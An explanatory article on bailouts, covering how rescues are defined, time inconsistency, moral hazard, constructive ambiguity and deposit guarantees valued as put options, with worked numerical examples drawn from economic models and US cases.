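# Time inconsistency, moral hazard and constructive ambiguity in bailout commitments

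## What a bailout is and who is protected by it

A bailout, or rescue, is public support that lets a failing firm, its creditors or its owners avoid losses they would otherwise bear. The authority that decides on a bailout may be a government, a central bank, or an agency such as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits. Most of the theory concerns banks, but the US government has also lent to New York City (1975) and guaranteed loans to the aircraft maker Lockheed (1971) and the car maker Chrysler (1979).

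Rescues are unpopular, and authorities often promise to end them. A stated purpose of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US reform after the financial crisis of 2008, was "to protect the American taxpayer by ending bailouts". *A Framework for Bailout Regulation* (2016) quotes President Obama's promise that Americans would "never again be asked to foot the bill for Wall Street's mistakes". Cheryl Block, a law professor who has studied rescues since the early 1990s, predicted that Congress would drop the pledge once the failure of some firm or industry threatened enough economic damage (Martin, 2012, *Financial regulatory systems fragmented and unprepared for next crisis, says bailout expert*).

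Block was describing time inconsistency, in which the best policy to announce beforehand is no longer the best one to carry out when the time comes. If firms foresee the rescue, they may take more risk or less care because someone else will bear part of the loss, which is known as moral hazard. Some central bankers have responded with constructive ambiguity, deliberately leaving unclear whether, when and on what terms a rescue would come.

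### Insolvency and illiquidity

A firm finances what it owns, its assets, with equity and debt. Equity is the owners' stake. Shareholders have no promise of repayment and keep whatever remains after the firm has paid everyone else. Debt is money the firm must pay back, and the people it owes are its creditors. A bank's depositors are creditors too. Regulators call equity and some similar funding "capital". Farag, Harland and Nixon (2013) explain in *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer, that capital is a form of funding that can absorb losses, not cash in a vault.

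A firm is insolvent when its assets are worth less than its debts, and illiquid when it cannot find the cash to pay what it owes today. *Liquidity and Solvency* (Whelan, 2025) illustrates the difference with a bank that has €50 of cash and €100 of loans, financed by €149 of deposits and €1 of equity. The bank could pay out a third of its deposits tomorrow. But if defaults cut the value of its loans to €98, it has €148 of assets against €149 of debts and is insolvent, even though it still has €50 of cash.

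The reverse case is a bank whose loans will eventually bring in more than enough to repay everyone, but which cannot meet withdrawals now or borrow the money to do so. If it must sell its loans in a hurry, it may get poor prices for them, and enough such sales will make it insolvent. During a panic, outsiders can rarely tell in time whether a bank is insolvent or only short of cash. An authority can therefore often present a rescue as help for a sound firm that is short of cash, which is sometimes true.

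### The order of losses

When a firm fails, the law sets the order in which claimants get paid, and those last in line bear losses first. The FDIC's *Dividends from Failed Banks* gives this order for US banks. The receiver, which winds up the bank, first covers its own costs. It then pays, in order, depositors, general creditors such as suppliers and ordinary bondholders, holders of subordinated debt (lenders who agreed in advance to be repaid after other creditors), and shareholders.

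A hypothetical bank has assets of 100, financed by 70 of deposits, 15 from general creditors, 7 of subordinated debt and 8 of equity. If it loses 5, the shareholders bear the whole loss and the bank survives. If it loses 12, the shareholders lose their 8 and the subordinated lenders lose 4. Depositors lose money only if losses exceed 30, leaving aside the receiver's costs. Each group of creditors is protected by the claims that absorb losses before theirs, and the smaller that protection, the more reason they have to monitor the bank.

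The FDIC protects small depositors by insuring each deposit up to a legal limit, which rose from $100,000 to $250,000 in October 2008. When a bank fails, the agency pays insured depositors or, more often, moves their accounts to a healthy bank, according to the FDIC's *Resolutions Handbook*. Depositors above the limit get their share as the receiver sells the bank's assets, which may take several years. The FDIC (2008) told customers that general creditors and stockholders mostly recover little or nothing.

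Firms other than banks go through ordinary bankruptcy, and under chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code a company can keep operating while its creditors negotiate over who gives up what. Block (1992), in *Overt and Covert Bailouts*, treats this as a private bailout, since the people with a stake in the firm make the sacrifices. The court cannot, however, force a dissenting creditor to accept less than a liquidation would have paid. Block describes a public bailout as in effect adding taxpayers to the list of interested parties.

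### What counts as a bailout

Block defines a bailout as government assistance or intervention designed to help enterprises in financial distress and prevent their failure. This purpose distinguishes it from other subsidies, such as a tax credit for research, which rewards an activity whether or not the firm is in trouble. Her definition does not require that the public lose money. Chrysler repaid all its guaranteed loans years early, and the government made $311.1 million on warrants (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) that it had taken as protection. Block still calls this a bailout because the government took a risk that commercial lenders had refused.

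The economist Deborah Lucas (2019), in *The financial crisis bailouts*, counts a rescue as a bailout only if it transfers value. She excludes rescues where the state collected a fair insurance premium beforehand or can credibly recover the full cost from the industry afterwards. She measures the cost at the time of the rescue, as the value of what the government hands over minus the value of what it can expect back, adjusted for risk. By that method, the American rescues of the 2008 crisis cost about $498 billion, including $311 billion for the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. News organisations that added up the cash flows instead calculated a profit.

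Lucas's test suits questions about public money better than questions about incentives. A creditor who expects to escape a loss has the same reason to be less careful whether taxpayers or other banks will cover it, so Block's wider sense of "bailout" is more useful for studying moral hazard.

### The forms a rescue takes

An emergency loan is the mildest form of bailout, at least in principle. The central bank acts as lender of last resort, lending to firms that nobody else will lend to in a crisis. Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, set out the classic rule in *Lombard Street* (1873). He wrote that in a panic the Bank of England should lend as much as the public asks for, at a very high interest rate, against all good banking securities. The high rate would deter those who did not need the money, and requiring good security would limit the help to sound borrowers.

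A loan on Bagehot's terms barely counts as a bailout by Lucas's test. She finds that the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes after 2007 put trillions of dollars potentially at risk but cost only about $21 billion, partly because many of the loans were short and well secured. A loan at a low rate or against doubtful security more clearly counts as one, because the lender takes on part of the loss.

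A guarantee is a promise by the authority to pay a firm's lenders if the firm does not. Governments find guarantees easy to give and to undercount because no money needs to change hands. Lucas (2024), in *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?*, puts the cost of Covid-19 loan guarantees in advanced economies at $330 billion and the potential losses from them at more than $4 trillion. Guarantees can carry conditions. Congress let a board guarantee up to $1.5 billion of Chrysler's debt only if the company found at least $1.43 billion elsewhere, much of it in concessions from its banks, workers, suppliers and dealers.

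A capital injection gives the firm new funding that can absorb losses. In 2008 the US Treasury put money into banks in exchange for warrants and preferred stock, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares. An injection can leave the old owners with very little if the government's claim ranks ahead of theirs.

All of these are what Block calls overt bailouts, which people can see and argue about. Her other category, covert bailouts, helps distressed firms through taxes, regulation or trade policy. Voters would not have seen several of her examples as rescues. A 1981 tax provision let loss-making companies sell their depreciation deductions, in effect, to profitable ones, and Chrysler reported gains of $68.3 million from it over three years. In the same year Congress relaxed clean-air requirements for the steel industry alone, citing its hardship. In 1983 the Reagan administration raised tariffs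 on imported motorcycles with engines above 700 cubic centimetres. Harley-Davidson was then the only American company making motorcycle engines of that size.

The definition of an indirect bailout is fuzzy, as Block admits, since a tariff or rule change usually has several motives. But the category matters for any promise to end bailouts. In *Measuring the True Cost of Government Bailout*, written after the Dodd-Frank Act, Block expected indirect bailouts to continue even if Congress eliminated overt ones.

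A limit on liability can also count as a bailout. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required nuclear power companies to buy all the private accident insurance they could get, then $60 million, and committed the government to cover up to $500 million more. Nobody had to pay for damage beyond $560 million, so the injured would have borne any remaining losses themselves. Block calls this a prospective bailout, one that the state grants before any failure. The label fits her own definition poorly, since no reactor company was in distress in 1957. She defends it on the ground that utility companies had told Congress they would not enter the business without protection against claims that could bankrupt them. Congress later replaced the government's indemnity with charges that the industry would pay after an accident, but kept a cap on liability.

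### Which claimants escape the loss

The most important fact about a bank rescue is whose losses it removes. Suppose the invented bank above loses 40 of its 100. The table shows the loss each group bears without a rescue and under increasingly generous rescues.

| Who bears the loss of 40 | No rescue | Rescue of depositors only | Rescue of all creditors | Rescue of creditors and owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
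| Shareholders (8) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Subordinated lenders (7) | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| General creditors (15) | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Depositors (70) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Taxpayers or an industry fund | 0 | 10 | 32 | 40 |

The rescue of Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender that failed in March 2023, is close to the case in the second column of figures. The Treasury, Fed, and FDIC (2023) announced that all depositors, including those above the insurance limit, would have access to their money the following Monday. Shareholders and certain unsecured debtholders got no protection, the senior managers lost their jobs, and the FDIC was to recover the cost of covering uninsured depositors through a special charge on other banks.

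A bailout can protect far more than insured deposits. Block reports that when the FDIC rescued Continental Illinois in 1984, it protected $30 billion of deposits, 90% of which came from uninsured foreign depositors or exceeded the insured amount. Owners sometimes benefit too. The FDIC first used its discretion to keep a bank open in 1971, at the small Unity Bank of Boston. According to Irvine Sprague, who cast the deciding vote, this gave stockholders a reprieve that the agency had not intended. He voted for the rescue because he feared that letting a minority-owned bank close would lead to riots.

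In 2008 the largest direct gains went to unsecured creditors, above all those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, while most shareholders of the rescued firms were, in Lucas's words, "wiped out". Lucas argues that owners gain earlier, while the firm is still healthy, because lenders who expect protection accept lower interest rates. Shareholders or employees keep the saving if competition is weak, and customers get it through lower prices if competition is strong.

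Block cites a 1991 report on Fannie Mae and similar enterprises by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. The auditors found that the enterprises' creditors behaved like insured depositors, even though the government had no legal duty to protect them. The government did protect them in the 2008 crash.

### The four-step sequence

Whether expectations of this kind make firms careless depends on the order in which people act. Economists usually study a sequence of four steps:

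1. The authority announces a policy, which may be a flat refusal to rescue, a rescue on stated terms, or something vague.
2. The firm chooses how much risk to take, and its creditors choose whether to lend and at what rate.
3. A shock arrives, and the firm may prove unable to pay.
4. The authority decides whether to rescue the firm, and which of its claimants to protect.

Vinogradov (2006), in *Bank Insolvencies, Regulatory Forbearance and Ambiguity*, uses a simple model in which the regulator announces a probability of rescue. The bank then takes deposits and divides them between a risky investment and a safe one. If the risky investment does badly and the bank cannot repay, the regulator either closes it and shares out what is left among the depositors, or taxes the next generation to repay them in full. Rescued depositors therefore pay nothing towards the rescue. When the deposits are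 made and invested, the depositors and the bank act on their beliefs about what the regulator would do if the bank could not repay.

Announcing a bailout policy is awkward. Bagehot complained that the Bank of England had never laid down a clear policy and that the public's uncertainty made panics worse. Yet when the US Comptroller General called in 1984 for guidelines on rescuing large firms and cities, the Department of Commerce objected that writing them would make aid look inevitable and encourage firms to seek it. Block shares some of that worry but still wants guidelines, provided they make clear that rescues will be rare.

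In 1991 Congress tried to make the promise not to bail out banks firmer by ordering the FDIC to deal with a failing bank in whatever way cost the insurance fund least, which would normally leave uninsured depositors with losses. But it kept an exception for cases in which the cheapest course would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Using the exception requires the votes of two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Federal Reserve's, and the agreement of the Treasury Secretary after consulting the President. In March 2023 both boards and the Treasury Secretary approved its use within a weekend.

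## Why a promise not to rescue is broken in a crisis

An authority can promise in good faith not to rescue failing firms and, without changing its aims, still have good reason to break the promise when a firm fails. Kydland and Prescott explained why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), an article on economic planning.

"Rules Rather than Discretion", Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper, gives the example of a flood plain where society would prefer that nobody built houses. Once people have built there, the government does better to pay for dams and levees than to let the houses flood. If people believed that the government would never build levees, they would live elsewhere. But they know that it will, so they build houses, and the army engineers then build the levees.

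Patents pose the same problem. Once somebody has invented a product, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but few people propose this because inventors would expect it and invent less. Governments mostly keep their word on patents, probably in part because patent holders would go to court if they did not. By the time a crisis arrives, few people will defend a promise not to rescue in the same way.

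Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, at each date, it is the best choice given everything that people have already done, and given that policymakers will choose in the same way later. The optimal policy also allows for the effect of expected policy on earlier decisions. Applied to rescues, let x be the risk a firm takes, r the help it receives, and C(x, r) the cost to society. The firm chooses x according to the help it expects. Before the firm has chosen, a little more help changes society's cost by

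∂C/∂r + (∂C/∂x)(dx/dr).

Rescuing a firm has a direct effect, which in a crisis is usually a saving. Expecting a rescue also leads firms to take extra risk, which has a cost. Once a firm has failed, it has already taken that risk, so only the direct effect matters to the decision. The best policy before a crisis is therefore the same as the best policy during it only if expecting help does not change the firm's behaviour, or if that behaviour does not matter to society.

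Policymakers who break a promise not to rescue need not be "stupid or evil", as Kydland and Prescott put it, or short-sighted. An authority that rescues a bank may have weighed every future consequence correctly. But by then, the expectation of a rescue has already influenced the bank's behaviour, and the authority's decision cannot change that.

Kydland and Prescott would make policymakers follow rules that are simple and slow to change. They suggest, for instance, that Congress legislate tax and monetary rules that take effect only after two years. For floods, the simplest rule would be "no flood relief, period", as the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* puts it. But Kydland and Prescott would make rules hard to change "in all but emergency situations", and a bank crisis is an emergency. The exception in the 1991 law on failing banks creates the same problem.

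### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical firm is systemic, meaning that its disorderly failure would seriously harm others. Each year its owners choose between a careful strategy, with a 2% chance of failure, and a risky one, with a 10% chance of failure and an extra profit of 1. If the firm fails and the authority lets it go, society loses 100, including 20 lost by the owners. If the authority rescues it, society loses 40 and the owners lose 5.

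If owners expect no rescue, being careful costs them 0.4 on average (2% of 20) and being risky costs them 1.0 (10% of 20, minus the extra profit of 1), so they choose to be careful. If they expect a rescue, being careful costs them 0.1 on average and being risky gains them 0.5, so they choose risk. The risky strategy raises the chance of failure by eight percentage points in return for the extra profit of 1, so it pays whenever failure would cost the owners less than 12.5.

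The table shows society's expected cost each year, counting the owners' extra profit as a gain to society.

| | Authority lets the firm fail | Authority rescues the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firm | 2% × 100 = 2.0 | 2% × 40 = 0.8 |
| Risky firm | 10% × 100 − 1 = 9.0 | 10% × 40 − 1 = 3.0 |

In both rows, a rescue costs 40 and refusing one costs 100, so an authority facing a failure rescues the firm whatever the owners did earlier. The owners can predict this, so they take the risk, and society's expected cost is 3.0. If the authority could bind itself to refuse, the expected cost would fall to 2.0.

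An authority can reach the lowest figure, 0.8, if the owners expect a refusal and then receive a rescue. It might manage that once by surprise, but not as a regular policy. It could also reach 0.8 with a rescue that still left the owners losing more than 12.5, since they would then be careful even though they expected the firm to survive.

### Why governments cancel bankruptcies

The example takes the damage from failure as given, without explaining why firms and their lenders sign contracts that can end in an expensive bankruptcy or why they would not avoid the expense themselves. Chari and Kehoe (2013) use a model to explain both in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*.

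In the model, investors fund firms run by skilled managers. A firm ends up either healthy or distressed, and the manager's effort makes health more likely. Investors can see whether the firm is healthy or distressed, but not how much effort the manager made. They can learn exactly how much the firm produced only by forcing it into bankruptcy. Bankruptcy reduces output because investors must then replace the manager with someone who knows the firm less well.

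The best contract in these conditions is ordinary debt. If the payment to investors depended on the output the manager reported, the manager would always report whichever figure led to the smallest payment. So the firm owes a fixed sum, and if it cannot pay, the investors take everything. Each bankruptcy wastes some output, but the manager has a strong reason to work at keeping the firm healthy, because he keeps whatever remains after the payment and gets nothing in a bankruptcy. Chari and Kehoe prove that a planner with the same limited information could not improve on these contracts.

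Once a firm is in distress, the effort is in the past and bankruptcy looks like pure waste. In the model, managers and investors can renegotiate at this point, but they will do so only if both sides gain, and reducing the debt enough to rule out bankruptcy would usually take money from the investors.

A government can get around this obstacle because it can tax people who are not party to the contract. It taxes the payments that all firms make to investors, uses the money to buy the distressed firm's debt at market value, which investors accept, and then cuts the debt to an amount the firm can certainly pay. The manager keeps the job, and the firm produces more. In the one-period version of the model, nothing discourages the government from doing this, so it prevents every bankruptcy. Managers foresee this and put in less effort, more firms become distressed, and society ends up worse off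 than if the government could not intervene.

*Bailouts, Time Inconsistency and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2009), an earlier version of the model, gives governments a different reason to intervene. Bankrupt firms must sell their assets to less productive users, and the more they sell, the lower the price. A firm and its lenders take the price as given when they decide whether to renegotiate. The government also counts the benefit to other firms when a rescue keeps assets off the market and holds prices up, so it will override some contracts that the private parties would have honoured. If sales had no effect on prices, the government and the private parties would be equally tempted to break contracts.

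The 2013 version shows that a well-meaning government can find rescues irresistible even without fire sales or a systemic firm, when a failure does no harm beyond the firm itself. The published article, *Bailouts, time inconsistency, and optimal regulation* (2016), presents this as an alternative to the common view that bailouts cure the inefficiencies of private markets. Its model assumes that private markets are efficient, so any inefficiency comes from the bailouts. Economists who defend rescues reject that assumption.

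### Limits on debt and a tax on size

In Chari and Kehoe's model, the government is more tempted to rescue firms when bankruptcies would destroy more output. A firm that borrows more increases this potential loss, which leads to higher taxes and weaker incentives for other firms when the government intervenes. Firms don't take this effect into account when they decide how much to borrow.

Chari and Kehoe propose limiting debt to a level at which the government would gain nothing by intervening. Suppose that in the worked example a debt limit reduces the cost of an unrescued failure from 100 to 35, while a rescue still costs 40. The authority then prefers to let the firm fail, even in a crisis. The owners know this and are careful, so society's expected cost falls to 0.7 plus the cost of the limit itself.

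However, by reducing managers' debt, the limit also reduces the threat of bankruptcy, which was useful. Chari and Kehoe find that society does better with the debt limit than with bailouts, but worse than if the government could keep its word. In the example, that would correspond to a limit costing between 1.3 and 2.3 a year.

They also show that the limit should be tightest when bankruptcies would destroy the most output. That could be in recessions, if recessions push more firms into distress, or in booms, if booms make projects larger so that each bankruptcy wastes more.

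The Dodd-Frank Act relies on a different tool. Its orderly resolution provision lets officials impose losses on the unsecured creditors of a failing firm while the firm continues to operate. In the Minneapolis Fed's *A Proposal to Eliminate the Distortions Caused by Bailouts*, Chari and Kehoe compare this tool with their own by listing three costs of bailouts:

- The taxes that pay for a bailout discourage people from working and saving.
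- If healthy firms pay instead, firms may not connect the taxes they pay in good times with the help they get in bad ones, and so they treat the help as a subsidy and borrow too much.
- Each firm becomes too large and too indebted because it ignores its own effect on how much the government will intervene.

Resolution deals with the costs of taxes and subsidies, because a failing firm's creditors bear the losses and know in advance that they will, but it leaves firms with an incentive to grow and borrow. A larger and more indebted financial sector would lose more in a wave of bankruptcies, so officials would cut debts further to prevent them. Those cuts move money from lenders to managers and the owners who run the firms, who then have less reason to avoid distress.

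Chari and Kehoe therefore propose a cap on each financial firm's debt relative to its equity, plus a tax on its size that reflects the cost its growth imposes on others (a Pigouvian tax). They also distrust resolution because it gives officials wide discretion to rewrite private contracts.

Cochrane (2016), in *Chari and Kehoe on Bailouts*, thinks Chari and Kehoe take a favorable view of resolution for the sake of argument. If so, their case for limits on debt and size is stronger than it looks, because it holds even if resolution works as Congress intended. But their case assumes that regulators choose the right limits and tax. The model takes the limits as given and leaves out banks' lobbying against them. A regulator still has one advantage over an authority facing a failure, because it sets the limit before firms borrow, when caution can still affect what they do.

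### Dishonesty, capture and soft budgets

Officials who break a promise not to rescue may have meant it when they made it, though people often assume they didn't. A dishonest authority and one with a time-inconsistency problem may make identical speeches and carry out identical rescues, but they want different things beforehand. The authority in the worked example would like to tie its own hands, since a kept promise costs society 2.0 and a broken one 3.0, whereas a dishonest authority would avoid any binding commitment.

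Political capture means that officials serve the firms they oversee instead of the public. A captured authority might spend 120 to rescue a firm whose failure would cost society only 100, while a public-spirited authority would not. Replacing captured officials with public-spirited ones would help, but it would not solve the problem that Kydland and Prescott describe, because public-spirited officials would still prefer a rescue that loses 40 to a failure that loses 100.

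In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because the estimate of 100 usually comes from the officials who want to justify the rescue or from the firm that wants one. For example, nobody could test Sprague's fear of riots, because the FDIC kept Unity Bank open. A single rescue can also have both causes.

The soft budget constraint is an older and broader idea. The Hungarian economist János Kornai introduced the term around 1980 to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies. When these firms lost money, the state covered the loss with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. Managers came to expect this help, so they paid less attention to costs and asked for more materials and investment than they could use well. Several of the channels Kornai described resemble what Block calls covert bailouts. His term applies whatever the state's reasons for helping a firm, which could include paternalism,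 politics and fear of unemployment as well as time inconsistency.

In 1995, Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed precisely how a soft budget constraint can arise without a state. In their model, a bank cannot tell good projects from poor ones when it first lends. Suppose a poor project costs 10 to start, turns out to need another 10 a year later, and then pays back 15. It loses 5 overall, so the bank would never have funded it knowingly. But once the first 10 is spent, lending another 10 to get back 15 is profitable. People with poor projects expect the second loan, so they apply. The bank would earn more if it could commit never to lend twice.

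Dewatripont and Maskin argued that many small lenders could solve this problem better than one large lender. A small bank that has already lent 10 may be unable to fund the second loan alone, so it must bring in another bank and share the proceeds, which gives it less reason to work at making the project succeed. If the second loan would then pay back only 9, no bank makes it, and people with poor projects stop applying. But good projects that are slow to pay off may lose their funding too.

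This resembles Chari and Kehoe's debt limit. In both cases the lender or the authority remains free to rescue, but an arrangement made in advance makes a rescue less attractive.

### Reputation

The most natural defence of a bare promise not to rescue is that refusing one rescue might convince other firms that the authority will refuse the next. The worked example shows how much this defence requires.

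Suppose owners believe the authority's promise until the authority breaks it once, and never believe it again. Refusing a rescue costs society an extra 60 in the year of the failure. Preserving the owners' belief saves 1.0 (3.0 minus 2.0) in each later year. Even without discounting future costs, the authority would need 60 years to recover the cost of refusing. With discounting, a saving of 1.0 a year starting next year is worth 1 divided by the discount rate. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the discount rate is below 1/60, or about 1.7% a year.

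Chari and Kehoe find the same kind of threshold when they repeat their model over many periods. An authority that is patient enough never bails out firms, because it does not want to damage managers' future incentives. Below a critical level of patience, and given a technical condition on the cost of effort, some bailouts are certain to happen. An authority of intermediate patience rescues some distressed firms but not others, which Chari and Kehoe point out is what governments do.

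These calculations overstate in one respect how well reputation deters rescues, because they assume a harsh penalty for breaking the promise. In Chari and Kehoe's version, a single unexpected rescue can lead everyone to expect complete bailouts forever. Real lenders may treat a rescue as a special case, particularly if the authority calls it one, and the authority then loses less by giving in.

Crises are also rare. A careful firm in the example fails once in fifty years on average, so its owners could wait decades to find out whether the promise was real. A central bank that wants a reputation for controlling inflation has several chances a year to show how it will act, while the authority that decides on rescues may get one in a generation, usually after the people who made the promise have left. Officials who expect to serve five more years and care only about costs in that time would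 weigh 60 saved now against about 5 lost later.

Reputation gives an authority a stronger reason to refuse a rescue when it deals with many firms whose failures are unrelated. Suppose a hundred firms like the one in the example all watch how the authority treats the others. If it rescues one, all hundred become risky and society loses 100 a year, so refusing pays for itself within a year. But if all hundred fail in the same crisis, rescuing them saves 6,000 at a cost of 100 a year, and refusing again takes 60 years to pay for itself. An authority can therefore build a reputation for closing ordinary failed banks without convincing anyone that it would let the whole banking system fail. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) shows that banks can exploit this by taking the same risks as each other.

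### Rescue as insurance

A kept promise is not always worth having, although the argument so far has assumed it is. The careful firm in the example still fails in 2% of years, and refusing to rescue it then costs society 60 more than necessary without changing anything the owners have already done.

The balance depends first on how much damage a failure would do. If an unrescued failure would cost less than 40, the authority would refuse to rescue even without a promise. Between 40 and 150, it would like to promise not to rescue but would break the promise in a crisis. Above 150, even a kept promise costs society more than 2% × 150 = 3.0 a year, which is the cost when everyone expects a rescue and the firm takes more risk as a result. For the most dangerous firms, then, refusing to rescue is the wrong policy even before the crisis, unless the authority can limit their risks another way.

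The balance also depends on how strongly owners respond. If the risky strategy raised the chance of failure only to 7.2%, owners who expected no rescue would still narrowly prefer to be careful. But if they expected a rescue and took the risk, society's cost would be 7.2% × 40 − 1 = 1.88, less than the 2.0 if the promise were kept.

Todd Keister develops this case more fully in *Bailouts and Financial Fragility* (2016), with a model of banks whose depositors may withdraw at any time. In a crisis the government helps depositors who would otherwise lose money, and pays for it by cutting other spending. This spreads the loss between private consumption and public services, as good insurance would. Banks foresee the help and hold too little cash. Banning rescues would make them hold more, but it would also increase losses for depositors who stay while others withdraw, which gives everyone more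 reason to withdraw early. The ban can therefore leave people worse off and make bank runs more likely. Keister prefers to allow rescues and tax banks' short-term debts, which discourages the behaviour that makes runs dangerous.

Rescues can also restart markets that have stopped working. In *Bailout Stigma*, Che, Choe and Rhee (2022) study firms that need to sell assets to pay for new investments. Buyers cannot tell good assets from bad ones, so they offer low prices, and owners of good assets refuse to sell. A government that buys the worst assets can revive the market for the rest. The model leaves out moral hazard because its firms make no decisions about effort or risk, so it cannot show whether the benefit of a rescue outweighs the harm caused by firms expecting one.

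Accepting a rescue carries a stigma because the market takes it as a sign that a firm is weak. Ford refused rescue loans in 2008 so that it could present itself as the healthiest of the Detroit car makers. A strong enough stigma would help keep firms careful by adding to what owners lose in a rescue, but officials in a crisis want less of it because it keeps firms from taking help that would steady the market. In October 2008 the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, pressed the heads of the nine largest banks to take public money together so that none of them would look weak. Che and colleagues find that, because of stigma, an authority may need to offer more generous terms than would otherwise be best, which departs from Bagehot's advice to lend at a high rate. An authority that had promised a harsh rescue might therefore be tempted to soften the terms in a crisis.

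Javier Bianchi's *Efficient Bailouts?* (2016) deals more directly with moral hazard, because firms in his model borrow more when they expect help. In a crisis, heavily indebted firms cannot raise enough money to invest, and partly reducing every firm's debt lets them recover faster. He finds that the extra borrowing does limited harm if the authority helps only in a general crisis and treats all firms alike, because no firm can then obtain help through its own recklessness. If the authority instead rescues particular firms when they get into trouble, the economy becomes much more exposed to crises.

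Zaretski (2025), in *Optimal macroprudential policy with preemptive bailouts*, extends the idea by having the state promise transfers to banks before any crisis. In his model, a banker can run off with a fraction of the bank's assets, so depositors limit their lending so that the banker still gains more by staying. If the state promises future payments to banks that survive, staying becomes more valuable, depositors can safely lend more, and the bank is less likely to run short of funds. New banks can fund these payments, so that the transfers add up to zero. Zaretski calculates that the best policy makes funding limits bind about a tenth as often and gives people a benefit worth up to 0.75% of their consumption.

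Zaretski calls these payments time consistent and says they create no moral hazard, because they do not depend on how an individual bank behaves. But the 0.75% gain comes from the version in which the policymaker can commit to a plan, and the gain is smaller without commitment. The payments are also not really bailouts by the definition used here, since they reward surviving banks and do nothing for a failing one. The model also casts doubt on Chari and Kehoe's debt cap. Zaretski finds that minimum capital requirements are generally ineffective, because unregulated banks sometimes borrow too little as well as too much, and a minimum corrects only excessive borrowing.

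Chari and Kehoe can reply that state insurance adds nothing if private contracts are already efficient, as they are in their model, but fire sales and bank runs are good reasons to doubt that assumption. A better reply is that the case for insurance depends on rescues unlike most of those in the historical record. In Bianchi's model, the rescue goes to all firms equally in a general crisis, whereas Continental Illinois, Chrysler and Lockheed were each rescued individually. In Keister's, the rescue comes with a tax that restrains banks beforehand, and owners who expect a free rescue pay no such tax. Insurance also doesn't remove the commitment problem, because an authority that planned to rescue firms only in general crises would still lose less by rescuing a large firm that failed alone than by letting it fail.

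## How an expected rescue changes the risks firms take

In the last section's worked example, the owners took the risky strategy because a rescue cut their loss from 20 to 5. A rescue can encourage risk even if it leaves the owners with nothing, as long as it protects the firm's lenders.

### The guarantee as a put option

Suppose a bank owes its lenders 95 and can buy either safe assets, which are certain to return 103, or risky ones, which will return 130 or 70 with equal chance. The risky assets return 100 on average, so anyone who bore all the gains and losses would expect to do better with the safe ones. But the bank's shareholders do not bear all the losses, because they can lose only what they invested.

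If the state guarantees the debt, lenders ask for only 95 whatever the bank buys. The owners then get 8 from safe assets, but an average of 17.5 from risky ones (35 half the time and nothing otherwise), so they choose the risky assets. When those assets return 70, taxpayers pay the missing 25, so the guarantee costs them 12.5 on average.

Unprotected lenders would charge more to fund the risky assets if they could see what the bank was buying. They would get only 70 in the bad outcome, so they would need 120 in the good one to receive 95 on average. The owners would then keep 10 half the time, or 5 on average, and would choose the safe assets.

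| | Lenders ask for | Owners expect | Taxpayers expect to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed debt, safe assets | 95 | 8 | 0 |
| Guaranteed debt, risky assets | 95 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Unprotected debt, safe assets | 95 | 8 | 0 |
| Unprotected debt, risky assets | 120 | 5 | 0 |

Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed that a guarantee of this kind is equivalent to a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price whatever it is worth at the time. An option to sell the bank's assets for 95 would pay 25 if they were worth 70 and nothing if they were worth 130, the same amounts the state pays under the guarantee. The owners of a guaranteed bank therefore hold its assets, owe 95, and have a free put option from the state. With the risky assets, their position is worth 100 − 95 + 12.5 = 17.5, where 12.5 is the value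 of the put.

The comparison let Merton estimate what a guarantee costs before any bank fails, using the method for pricing options that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published in 1973. The comparison also explains why a guarantee rewards risk. The holder of an option gains from good outcomes and avoids the bad ones, so an option is worth more when outcomes vary more. If the risky assets returned 150 or 50, their average would still be 100, but the guarantee would be worth 22.5 instead of 12.5.

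A guarantee is also worth more to a bank that owes more. With the original risky assets, it would be worth 5 to a bank that owed 80 and nothing to one that owed 70. *On the valuation of deposit institutions*, a Cleveland Fed working paper, describes an underpriced guarantee as capital that the government has in effect put into the bank, and notes that the guarantee's value grows as the owners' stake shrinks. If the bank in the example owed less than 76, its owners would choose the safe assets even with a full guarantee, because they would bear more of the loss in the bad outcome.

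A fee based on risk could also remove the temptation. If the state charged 12.5 in advance for guaranteeing a bank with risky assets and nothing for one with safe assets, the owners would expect 5 from risk and 8 from safety. A flat fee of 4 would leave them expecting 13.5 from risk and 4 from safety, so they would still choose risk. An authority that has promised not to rescue anyone can hardly charge for a rescue, even if people expect one.

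A possible rescue can affect the owners' choice even if lenders are not sure of it. Suppose the state has guaranteed nothing, but lenders think it might repay them in full if the bank fails. If they put the chance at 14%, they will fund the risky assets in return for a promised repayment of about 114, and the owners can expect about 8 from either choice. If lenders think a rescue is more likely than that, the owners choose the risky assets.

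### Discipline, cheap funding and growth

The lenders in the example restrained the bank by finding out what it was buying and charging accordingly, and creditor discipline requires both. If unprotected lenders could not see the bank's assets, they could not safely charge only 95, because the owners would then buy the risky assets. They would charge 120 instead. At that price, safe assets would leave the owners with nothing, so the bank would buy the risky ones anyway, and the owners would expect 5.

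Such owners would expect 8 if lenders could see their assets, so they would pay up to 3 for an outside audit that lenders trusted. Owners with guaranteed debt have no such reason to disclose their assets, and their lenders have no reason to ask. A guarantee therefore does the most harm when it covers lenders who could have monitored the bank, such as other banks and large bondholders. Small depositors rarely had much influence on the bank's risks anyway.

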